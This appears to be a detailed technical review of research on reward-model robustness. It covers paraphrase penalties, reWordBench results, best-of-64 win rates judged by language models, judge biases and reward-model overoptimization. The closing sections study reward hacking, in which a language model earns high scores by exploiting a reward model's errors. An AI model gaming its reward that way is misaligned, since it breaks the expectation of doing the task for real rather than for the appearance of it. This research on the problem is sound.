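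They used a permutation test to check whether the average decline could be due to chance. They flipped the sign of each pair's change in probability at random, recomputed the average, and repeated this many times. They counted the decline as significant if random flipping rarely produced one as large. They also corrected for the false alarms expected from running ten tests per model.

On chat pairs, typos in the prompt significantly lowered confidence in 11 of the 26 models, synonyms in the answers in 20, and translation of the answers in 22. Math and code pairs were much less affected. So the models were weakest on changes to the wording of answers, which is where candidates in a pool differ. However, a reward model's confidence can fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing which of the two answers it ranks higher, so best-of-n would still pick the same one.

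The two studies also got different results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. Zang and colleagues found no significant decline under any of their ten changes, and the decline for synonyms was close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by 14.5 points under paraphrase. The studies used different pairs, rewordings and measures, and Zang and colleagues' chat subset has only 129 samples by the count in *RM-R1*. Any of these could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a reward model that passes one robustness test may fail another.

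### The paraphrase penalty and its control

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a more robust reward model by training an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased each answer $y$ into $\tilde{y}$, using the same instruction that produced the benchmark's paraphrases. The loss for the regularized reward model is the regression loss plus $\alpha$ times the squared gap between the scores of $y$ and $\tilde{y}$, with $\alpha = 10$ by default. In preliminary experiments, paraphrasing the prompts and using other forms of the loss worked less well.

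The paraphrases also give the model more text to learn from, which could help without any penalty. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues trained a third model that treats each paraphrase as one more example with the same rating. This data-augmentation model minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(RM(x,y)-s)^2 + (RM(x,\tilde{y})-s)^2\right]$$

The two methods are closer relatives than they look. Write $a$ for the score of the original answer and $b$ for the score of its paraphrase. A little algebra gives

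$$(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2 = 2\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-s\right)^2+\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$$

Data augmentation therefore also penalizes a gap between the two scores, but only a quarter as heavily as it penalizes an error in their average. The regularized loss with $\alpha = 10$ weights the gap ten times as heavily as the error on the original answer.

In a made-up example, an answer has a rating of 4, and the reward model scores it 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. The regularized loss is $0.25 + 10 = 10.25$. If the model scored both versions 3, the regularized loss would fall to 1, even though the original answer's score would be further from its rating. The augmentation loss would fall only from 2.5 to 2. A strong penalty can thus make a network somewhat less accurate on ordinary answers if that is the easiest way to make the scores match.

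### Results by subset

Wu and colleagues report these accuracies for the three reward models. The last column is the drop under paraphrasing, and the column before it averages over all transformations.

| Subset | Reward model | Original | Transformed | Drop | Drop on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| | Data augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 3.1 |
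| | Regularized | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| | Data augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| | Regularized | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| | Regularized | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
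| | Data augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| | Regularized | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

The regularized model has the smallest overall drop in every subset. Data augmentation has the second smallest each time, so the extra text explains part of the improvement and the penalty adds to it. On transformed pairs, the regularized model is more accurate than the standard one in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. This transfer is somewhat surprising because most of these transformations are very different from the paraphrases it trained on, and HelpSteer2 contains no explicit coding or math data.

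Despite this improvement, the regularized model is less accurate than the standard one on the original pairs in all four subsets. It correctly ranks about 11 fewer of the 358 Chat pairs and about 19 fewer of the 456 Chat Hard pairs.

The drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs can shrink because accuracy on transformed pairs rises or because accuracy on original pairs falls. In Chat Hard, the drop shrank by almost half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, which Wu and colleagues present as a headline result. Accuracy on transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points and accuracy on original pairs fell by 4.2, so more than half of the reduction came from doing worse on the original pairs.

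Safety is the clearest case of the drop shrinking without better accuracy on transformed pairs. The drop fell from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the regularized model's accuracy on transformed pairs also fell, from 75.3% to 73.1%. The gap narrowed because accuracy on the original pairs fell more. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn to be robust on safety questions because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. As they point out, it has none for coding or math either, yet accuracy on transformed pairs rose in both.

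Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Across three training runs of a standard reward model in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for average RewardBench accuracy but 3.6 points for Safety accuracy. The regularized model's 2.2-point deficit on transformed Safety pairs is smaller than that Safety standard deviation. A fall in all four subsets at once is less likely to be due to chance, though one unlucky run could lower several of them together.

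### Accuracy on paraphrased pairs

Real candidates rarely contain ciphers or look-alike letters, but they often phrase the same content differently. The paraphrase column is therefore the most relevant to best-of-n, and the regularized model's advantage is smallest there.

On Chat Hard, the penalty reduced the drop on paraphrases from 6.6 to 6.4 points, a difference of about one pair in 456. On Reasoning, the drop grew from 4.9 to 5.5. That subset consists of math and code, where Wu and colleagues list paraphrasing as inapplicable, and they do not explain where the Reasoning figure comes from. The penalty helped more on Chat, where the drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4, and on Safety, where it fell from 11.8 to 3.9.

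Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often each reward model ranks paraphrased pairs correctly. The estimate is rough because the original accuracies in the table may not come from exactly the same mix of pairs.

| Subset | Standard | Data augmentation | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.6% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Chat Hard | 64.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
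| Safety | 72.8% | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning | 81.7% | 80.3% | 79.4% |

By this estimate, the regularized model is slightly better than the standard one on paraphrased Chat pairs, better on Safety, and worse on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Data augmentation, the simpler method, does better than the regularized model on all four. So the penalty helps almost entirely on the other transformations, such as inserted instructions, ciphers and typos.

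Oddly, the model trained on paraphrases was no more robust to them on Chat Hard. One possible reason is that some paraphrases inadvertently change an answer's content, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* argues. When the two answers differ only subtly, such a change could make the original label wrong, and no training method should remove the part of the drop caused by wrong labels. Another possible reason is that the two scores are often close on hard pairs, so even a small remaining sensitivity to wording reverses their order. Wu and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations.

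### Increasing the strength of the penalty

Wu and colleagues also trained models with different values of $\alpha$ and tested them on Ignore Above. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% on the original pairs to 28.2% on the transformed ones. With $\alpha = 10$, it fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with $\alpha = 20$, from 80.2% to 72.0%. Accuracy on the transformed pairs was lower with $\alpha = 5$ (57.1%) than with $\alpha = 3$ (59.5%), but the overall trend is too large to be noise.

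The 28.2% figure is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the standard model systematically ranked the better answer lower. It may have given a low score to any answer that repeated text the prompt said to ignore. A person who saw "Dolphin and shark." followed by an instruction to ignore it might also hesitate over an answer consisting of exactly those words. The transformation is supposed to preserve the ranking, but a reversal here may partly reflect a different reading of the prompt.

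It is also unclear why a penalty on paraphrased answers should help with an altered prompt. One explanation is that the model learned to rely more on the content of the text and less on its surface. A worse possibility is that its scores came to depend less on the prompt in general. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt would have no drop on Ignore Above, the ciphers or the jailbreaks. Every value of $\alpha$ above zero that Wu and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on the original pairs, which is compatible with either explanation. A test of sensitivity, like the mismatched questions described earlier, could distinguish them, but reWordBench contains only changes that are supposed to leave the ranking unchanged.

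### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Wu and colleagues defend the trade-off, arguing that overfitting may inflate accuracy on the original pairs and that transformed pairs are a better guide to how a reward model performs in practice. The math formats support their argument, since a model that rewards boxed answers gains accuracy on RewardBench without being any better at math. Developers have also had time to tune their models to RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on its successor.

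The argument is weaker for best-of-n, though, because the candidates are ordinary text, like the original RewardBench pairs. If the regularized model's accuracy on ordinary conversation pairs is 3 or 4 points lower, its pairwise error on a real candidate pool could well be higher, and Sriraman and Block's theorem depends on that error.

The trade is not inevitable. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains a reward model called Crome on two kinds of additional pairs. In some, a language model has deliberately improved or damaged an answer in a single respect, such as factual accuracy. In others, two answers are attached to an unrelated question and labeled as a tie. The paper reports these accuracies for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly:

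| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome gained 6.6 points on the original RewardBench pairs and 12.7 on the transformed ones, while its accuracy on data like its own training set hardly changed. This is probably because Crome learned from edited answers which differences should affect the score, whereas a paraphrase penalty teaches a model only which differences should not. The comparison with the regularized model is indirect because the two studies used different language models and training data. The Crome team also rebuilt reWordBench, using GPT-4o for the paraphrases, because Wu and colleagues had not released the data. Within the Crome experiments, the variant that was most accurate on RewardBench was not the most accurate on reworded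 pairs.

### From preference pairs to candidate pools

Ranking tests thus partly support the first step in the argument, that training can make a reward model more robust. The paraphrase penalty made rankings more stable on average and under changes the model had never seen, but it did not make them more stable under paraphrase on two of the four subsets. No accuracy figure can show whether any of this changes the output of best-of-n.

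The standard model is wrong on 6.4% of the original Chat pairs and the regularized model on 9.5%. The two models disagree on 3.1% of the pairs if the regularized model repeats every error of the standard model, and on 15.9% if they share no errors. Both cases give the same accuracies, and the published figures do not show which is closer to the truth.

Even a known rate of disagreement between two reward models would not show whether they select different answers, because best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose the models rank a pool of 64 candidates, which contains 2,016 pairs. If their rankings differ only in the order of the top two candidates, they agree on 2,015 pairs but select different answers. If they agree on the best candidate but rank the other 63 in opposite orders, they disagree on 1,953 pairs (97%) but select the same answer.

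The pairs in RewardBench also differ from pairs in a best-of-n pool. Each RewardBench pair has a clear winner by design, and its two answers may come from different language models. The best candidates in a pool of 64 come from one base policy and may be almost equally good, in which case picking a different one makes little difference to quality. Wu and colleagues also ran the two reward models on actual pools, with n = 64.

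## The head-to-head experiment and how to read its win rates

Wu and colleagues used their standard and regularized reward models to select answers from pools of 64, then used a language model to judge which selections were better. In the best case, the judge preferred the regularized model's selection on 59% of prompts. Unlike a ranking test, this kind of experiment covers every step from the training method to the quality of the output. But the 59% is easy to misread, and robustness is only one of several possible causes.

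### How the experiment worked

The base policy was the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model that Wu and colleagues had also turned into their reward models. It generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The prompts were all 2,985 from RewardBench and the first 3,000 from UltraFeedback, a larger collection of prompts with AI-rated answers.

In a third setting, known as RAFT, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base policy on best-of-64 picks for 90% of the UltraFeedback prompts. They trained one language model on the standard reward model's picks and another on the regularized model's. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one answer to every RewardBench prompt. RAFT is weaker evidence about best-of-n, because a fine-tuned model only imitates the picks and may lose any small differences between the two sets.

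Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the outputs. Each judge saw the prompt and both answers and was told to reply 1 or 2 depending on which answer most people would prefer. Neither judge could call a tie, so the paper counts a tie only when the two systems' outputs are identical.

Wu and colleagues report an advantage for the regularized model in all six comparisons, which cover three settings with two judges each. The highest win rate, 59%, must come from the Llama judge, because it already appeared in their March 2025 preprint, before they added Qwen as the second judge.

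### Ties and Elo points

The paper's chart divides the prompts into three groups: wins for the regularized model, wins for the standard model, and identical outputs. So the 59% win rate is a share of all prompts, and the remaining 41% includes both losses and ties. The size of the advantage depends on how much of that 41% is ties. The table shows the advantage for three made-up tie rates.

| Identical outputs | Losses | Win rate, ties as half a win | Win rate, ties left out | Elo gap, ties as half a win |
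|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 59% | 59% | 63 |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 66% | 100 |
| 20% | 21% | 69% | 74% | 139 |

The last column uses the Elo scale from chess, which turns a win rate $p$ into a gap between two ratings:

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A player rated 1,563 should score 59% against one rated 1,500. Ties can only raise that figure, so the rating gap in this setting is at least 63 points.

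Two reward models that picked at random from the same 64 candidates would choose the same one 1.6% of the time. Reward models trained on the same data should agree more often than that, and identical outputs are even more likely when the base policy writes the same short answer several times. A paper could correctly report 59% wins, 20% ties and 21% losses as a win rate of 59%, as 69% by counting each tie as half a win, or as 74% by excluding ties. Sriraman and Block count ties as half a win, which has the advantage that two equally good systems always get 50%.

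The "up to 59%" win rate is the highest of three results. Because each result rests on about 3,000 prompts, picking the highest adds less than a percentage point through luck. But if the settings really differ, the typical advantage is smaller than 59% suggests.

### The ceiling of 98.5%

Wu and colleagues also compared their systems with a single answer from the base policy, and report win rates of 60% to 80%. For comparison, a perfect reward model, which always picks the best of the 64 candidates, would win 98.5% of the time. The candidates and the single answer are 65 independent draws from the same model, so if no two are equally good, the single answer is the best of them only 1 time in 65. With n candidates, the maximum win rate is $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for best-of-4.

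On the Elo scale, win rates of 60% to 80% over the base policy are gains of 70 to 241 points, and the ceiling is 722. The 59% result looks better on this scale. In the best setting, switching from the standard to the regularized reward model added at least 63 points, almost as much as the weakest aligned system gained over the base policy.

Reward model errors and judge errors both keep the measured win rate below the 98.5% ceiling. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever of the two it is. A perfect reward model would then win only 79% of the comparisons, since $0.985 \times 0.8 + 0.015 \times 0.2 = 0.79$. Real judges make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better, so the real limit is probably higher. Still, a measured win rate of 80% does not mean that a better reward model could gain another 18 points.

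In the comparison between the two reward models, the opponent also chooses from 64 answers, so it is much harder to beat than a random draw and the 98.5% ceiling does not apply. In the illustration with normal distributions, a reward model with noise $t = 0.5$ beats one with $t = 1$ about 67% of the time if each draws its own pool of 64. Even a perfect reward model beats the $t = 1$ model only about 78% of the time. By that standard, a 59% win rate is a moderate improvement.

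### Answers of similar length

A reward model could win by picking longer answers if the judge favors them. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language-model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the annotators did so in 60.2%. For overall quality, the judges' extra preference for length was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and about zero when the lengths were within 25% of each other.

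Wu and colleagues checked for this by keeping only pairs of non-identical outputs that differed by at most three tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. The table shows the regularized model's win rate on these pairs. The last two columns give the 95% interval, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, for the smallest and largest sample size $N$.

| Judge | Setting | Win rate | Interval with 100 pairs | Interval with 250 pairs |
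|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Best-of-64, RewardBench | 58% | 48–68% | 52–64% |
| Llama | Best-of-64, UltraFeedback | 57% | 47–67% | 51–63% |
| Llama | RAFT, RewardBench | 52% | 42–62% | 46–58% |
| Qwen | Best-of-64, RewardBench | 50% | 40–60% | 44–56% |
| Qwen | Best-of-64, UltraFeedback | 54% | 44–64% | 48–60% |
| Qwen | RAFT, RewardBench | 47% | 37–57% | 41–53% |

The margin of error is about 10 points with 100 pairs and 6 points with 250. Wu and colleagues conclude that, overall, the regularized model "still outperforms" the standard one when length is controlled.

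That conclusion is reasonable for the Llama judge and best-of-64. The 58% rules out an even split if it comes from at least about 150 pairs, and the 57% does if it comes from at least about 195. The two results average 57.5%, and the confidence interval for that average stays just above 50% even with only 100 pairs each. Both figures are close to the headline 59%, so length probably explains little of this judge's preference.

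The Qwen results neither support nor refute the conclusion. They average 50.3%, and every interval includes an even split. But the two best-of-64 results average 52% with a margin of 4 to 7 points, so the true win rate on such pairs could easily be 55%. Wu and colleagues say that the Qwen judge did favor the regularized model on the full sets of prompts. Perhaps much of that preference was about length, or perhaps the smaller sample was too noisy to show it.

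The length check also covers an unusual group of prompts. Only 3% to 8% of the pairs passed the filter, and two different answers are most likely to have lengths within three tokens of each other when both are short. The judge's preference on short answers may be stronger or weaker on the long ones that make up most chatbot conversations.

### How well judges agree with people

Wu and colleagues defend their use of language-model judges as a standard protocol whose results earlier studies found to correlate well with human judgments on dialogues. They add that their two judges were trained differently, so a result that holds for both is less likely to be specific to one model.

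Recent studies give the first argument some support. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two model judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared the same pairs of dialogues. Where neither side called a tie, the judges agreed with people 76% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to compare research ideas. With ties as a third verdict, they matched human verdicts 64% and 65% of the time, while two people matched each other 44% of the time. In both cases, it was rare for one side to prefer the first idea and the other side the second.

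In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), by contrast, the judges, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed with two human evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other. The overall win rates were still close. The judges preferred one system on 65% to 72% of queries, and the two evaluators preferred it on 67% and 68%. Win rates can be close despite disagreement on individual answers because the errors can partly cancel in the total. GPT-6 Sol also agreed with the evaluators less often when it was forced to choose between two answers, the method Wu and colleagues used, than when the researchers compared its separate scores.

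The evidence for the judges used in this experiment is weaker. Mikhailov and colleagues tested one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, along with Llama-3.1-70B, a slightly later version of the Llama judge. Averaged over languages and five criteria such as truthfulness and safety, Qwen matched the human label 46% of the time and Llama 56%, compared with 69% for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the disagreement comes from ties, which people called far more often than the judges did. This matters for best-of-64 because the two picks come from one base policy and may be about equally good. A person might call such a pair a tie, but a judge that must answer 1 or 2 will decide based on some minor feature.

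A second judge helps less than it seems to, because judges make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with each other more than with people. When one of the five was wrong about a pair, another was also wrong 69% of the time. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotators disagreed. So if the Llama and Qwen judges both score a certain style higher and people don't care about that style, the judges' agreement is no evidence of quality.

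The defense also doesn't fit most of the RewardBench prompts. The earlier studies that Wu and colleagues cite looked at dialogues, but only 814 of the 2,985 prompts come from RewardBench's two conversational subsets. The other 73% are about safety, coding and math. A judge that reads a program without running it can miss a bug. A single win rate for the whole mixture could also hide losses on safety prompts, where the regularized model ranked fewer preference pairs correctly than the standard one. The defense fits the UltraFeedback prompts better.

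### What judge errors do to a win rate

Suppose people would prefer the regularized model's output on a share $\pi$ of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge agrees with them on those prompts, and $q_0$ the chance that it agrees on the prompts where people prefer the standard model's output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the win rate that the judge will report:

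$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts the wins that the judge recognizes, and the second counts the losses that it mistakes for wins.

If a judge agrees with people 76% of the time, whichever system's output they prefer, it gives the regularized model a 59% win rate when the true figure is 67%. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, so in this case the experiment understates the advantage. But suppose the judge agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer the regularized model's output and only 67% of the time when they prefer the other, which still averages 76%. This judge gives a 59% win rate even if people are evenly split. Overall agreement with people therefore can't show whether 59% is too low or too high without knowing whether the judge's errors favor one system.

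Researchers can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a small set of pairs with human labels and then solve the formula for $\pi$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) did this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six models tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the same correction gave confidence intervals 76 to 96 points wide with human labels for 10% of the data, though other methods did better. It also found that a judge's error rates vary a lot from one pair of models to another. For example, GPT-4o-mini overestimated how often people preferred Claude 4 Opus. Error rates from other studies are therefore a poor guide to the Llama judge's error rates on these two reward models, and Wu and colleagues collected no human labels of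 their own.

The order of the answers may also bias the judge toward one model. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. The Llama 3.1 judge named a different winner after the swap in 47% of cases, and the Qwen 2.5 judge in 42%. Across the four model families they tested, judges chose the first answer 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues do not say how they ordered the answers. If the order was random, position only adds noise that pulls the result toward 50%. If the regularized model's answer always came first, position alone could have produced the 59%. A fixed order is unlikely, though, because it would probably have pushed the Qwen results on answers of similar length well away from 50%.

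### Llama as paraphraser and judge

Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases used to train the regularized reward model and was also a judge of the responses that model picked. Training the reward model to score Llama's paraphrases like the originals may have led it to give higher scores to text that sounds like Llama. If the judge also prefers such text, the regularized model would win for a reason unrelated to quality.

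Awuni and colleagues provide some evidence for the second half of this explanation. They compared the support that each model family's answers got from a judge of the same family with the support they got from judges of the other families. The same-family judge gave more support in all four cases, by 3.4 points for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. Each judge could also predict answers from its own family more easily, word by word. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the effect shrank by 61%, although they warn that this doesn't prove that predictability is the cause.

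Other studies disagree about how common such favoritism is:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate their own answers, but that Llama 3 8B underrates its own.
- Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and answering model that Mikhailov and colleagues examined showed a bias of 5 to 11 points toward the judge's own model or family. Llama-3.3-70B was slightly biased against its own answers.
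- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave their own answers higher win rates than reference judgments did.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no premium for a model's own text at all. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favored their own answers and nine did the reverse.

Llama judges' bias toward Llama text seems to be small or even negative. It should be smaller still in this experiment, because one base policy wrote all the candidates. Any general bias toward Llama text applies to both systems, so only differences in style within a pool could favor one of them. The 3.4 points for Llama came from comparisons between different families. That figure may be too low, because Awuni and colleagues score a pair as a tie whenever the swap changes the winner, which hides some favoritism.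 Even so, it would be surprising if favoritism explained all of a 9-point margin over an even split.

The Qwen judge provides a check on favoritism because Qwen had no part in writing the paraphrases. It also preferred the regularized model on the full sets of prompts, which counts against favoritism. On answers of similar length, the Llama judge was 8, 3 and 5 points more favorable to the regularized model than the Qwen judge in the three settings. Some favoritism could explain this gap, but with so few pairs it could also be chance.

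### Extra data, penalty strength and combined ratings

Wu and colleagues did not run the best-of-64 experiment on their data-augmentation model, which was trained on the same paraphrases without the penalty. In the ranking tests, that model seemed to do at least as well as the regularized model on paraphrased pairs, so it might well have had a 59% win rate too. That would still suggest that training on paraphrases is useful, but developers could then skip the penalty.

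They also varied the penalty strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 20 in a ranking test, but used only the default of 10 for best-of-64, which gives only two points on the curve of win rate against $\alpha$. Win rates at more values would have been informative. If the win rate rose steadily with $\alpha$ along with robustness, it would be harder to attribute the result to an accident of training. If it peaked at a low $\alpha$ and then fell, that would suggest that the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs eventually outweighs the gain in robustness.

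The result is a bit puzzling because the regularized model ranked 3 to 4 percentage points fewer of the ordinary conversation pairs correctly, yet the judges preferred its picks. Accuracy on those pairs may be a poor guide, as Wu and colleagues argue. The model's ranking of the best responses may also have improved while its average accuracy fell. Or its picks may appeal to the judges for some reason other than quality.

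One such reason could be how these reward models produce a score. HelpSteer2 rates each answer on five scales, and the reward model predicts all five. Wu and colleagues combine the predictions into one number, using fixed weights from the HelpSteer2 paper's 70B model. A penalty might reduce the spread of some predictions more than others. That would change how much each scale affects the score, and could change which answers win even if the model were no better at recognizing paraphrases. Nobody has tested whether this happened, though comparing the five predictions before and after adding the penalty would take little work.

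### Variation between training runs

With 3,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error around a 59% win rate is only 1.8 percentage points. That margin covers variation from the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs, which also matters because training again with a different random seed would give a somewhat different reward model and different picks.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this kind of luck for language models by repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. The ratio won't be the same for reward models tested on 3,000 prompts, because a larger test reduces only the variance from the choice of questions.

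*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and had them score the same answers. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. Some of that spread could come from models scoring every answer higher or lower by a constant amount, which wouldn't change which answer they pick, but it would be odd if none of it affected the picks.

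If the two training methods were equally good, random variation between training runs would scatter the win rates of repeated experiments around 50%. For 59% to be unremarkable, the standard deviation of that scatter would have to be about 4.6 points. That seems large, but nobody has measured it for these models. Training two standard reward models with different seeds and comparing their picks would give a first idea of its size.

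Wu and colleagues stress that the regularized model won consistently across prompts, methods and judges. This makes it less likely that one odd set of prompts was responsible, but it doesn't rule out an unlucky training run for the standard model. The same two reward models chose the answers in all six comparisons, so a standard model from an unlucky run would have lost all six.

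## Experiments with other robust reward models and with larger n

Wu and colleagues compared one pair of reward models at one value of n. Other teams have trained robust reward models in other ways, and some have varied n from 2 to several thousand. Most wanted a reward model that stays reliable under strong selection or on unfamiliar text, which differs somewhat from giving paraphrases the same score. They also scored the outputs differently, using a larger reward model, a language-model judge or an answer key.

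### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Asking people to rate thousands of outputs at every value of n would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated the score from this "gold" model as the true reward. The gold model scored pairs of answers from a language model, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n with the smaller models and measured the gold scores of the answers those models selected.

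As n grew, the gold score of the picks rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the theory section, and fitted this curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the base policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gain rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

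They attribute $\beta$ mostly to selection favoring answers unlike those in the training data, where a high score no longer indicates high quality. They found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, which they interpret as growing robustness. Ordinary noise in the scores mainly lowers $\alpha$.

The table shows the gain $R$ for made-up coefficients. The last two columns show what happens if training raises $\alpha$ or lowers $\beta$.

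| n | $d$ | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$ | $\alpha=1.1$, $\beta=0.2$ | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.66 |

Raising $\alpha$ and lowering $\beta$ both help more at larger n, so a gain that grows with n does not prove that a reward model has become more robust. The rate of growth is more informative, because the benefit of a higher $\alpha$ is proportional to $d$, which grows 2.2-fold between n = 4 and n = 64, while the benefit of a lower $\beta$ is proportional to $d^2$, which grows 5-fold.

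Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust under best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If that were generally true, robustness training could improve the selected outputs only by making the reward model more accurate on held-out pairs. A convincing robustness method would have to beat a standard reward model that is just as accurate on those pairs.

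Gold scores come from a reward model, not from people, and Gao and colleagues warn that their small models may resemble the gold model more than they would resemble people. Rewording adds another problem, because the gold model may score some phrasings higher than others. Since its scores are treated as correct, a small model that had learned to ignore phrasing would be marked down for it.

### Ensembles of reward models

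Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In some runs they mislabeled 25% of the training pairs, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of pairs. Their main change was to replace the single reward model with an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same pairs with different random seeds.

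They tried three ways of combining the five scores. Mean optimization takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, which is large when the five models disagree. They found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best. Suppose five models score B and D from the leap-year pool like this:

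| Candidate | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 2.9, 2.7, 2.8, 2.6, 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.79 |
| D (contains an error) | 3.6, 3.5, 3.4, 1.2, 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.59 |

The mean picks D. The other two rules pick B because one of the five models gives D a low score.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization, with or without mislabeled pairs. Optimizing the ensemble's mean score did lead to overoptimization when 25% of the labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

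With clean labels, all three rules gained about the same amount. Averaging several models cancels some of their independent errors, so most of that gain looks like better plain accuracy. The noisy-label runs are better evidence of robustness, because the two cautious rules avoided a decline that averaging did not prevent. These runs also suggest that the benefit grows with n, since the cautious rules help most where the other curves decline.

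Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning and reached less optimistic conclusions. Their ensembles outperformed single reward models, and worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors, because all the members made similar errors. If all five models overrate lists by similar amounts, for example, the variance is small and even the lowest score is too high.

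A gold model cannot expose a flaw it shares with the small models, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Coste and colleagues relied on gold scores and some sample outputs, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues describe specific kinds of reward hacking that survived ensembling. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles also differed only in fine-tuning, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker kind of ensemble. An ensemble whose members all overrate the same phrasing would be no more robust to rewording than a single model.

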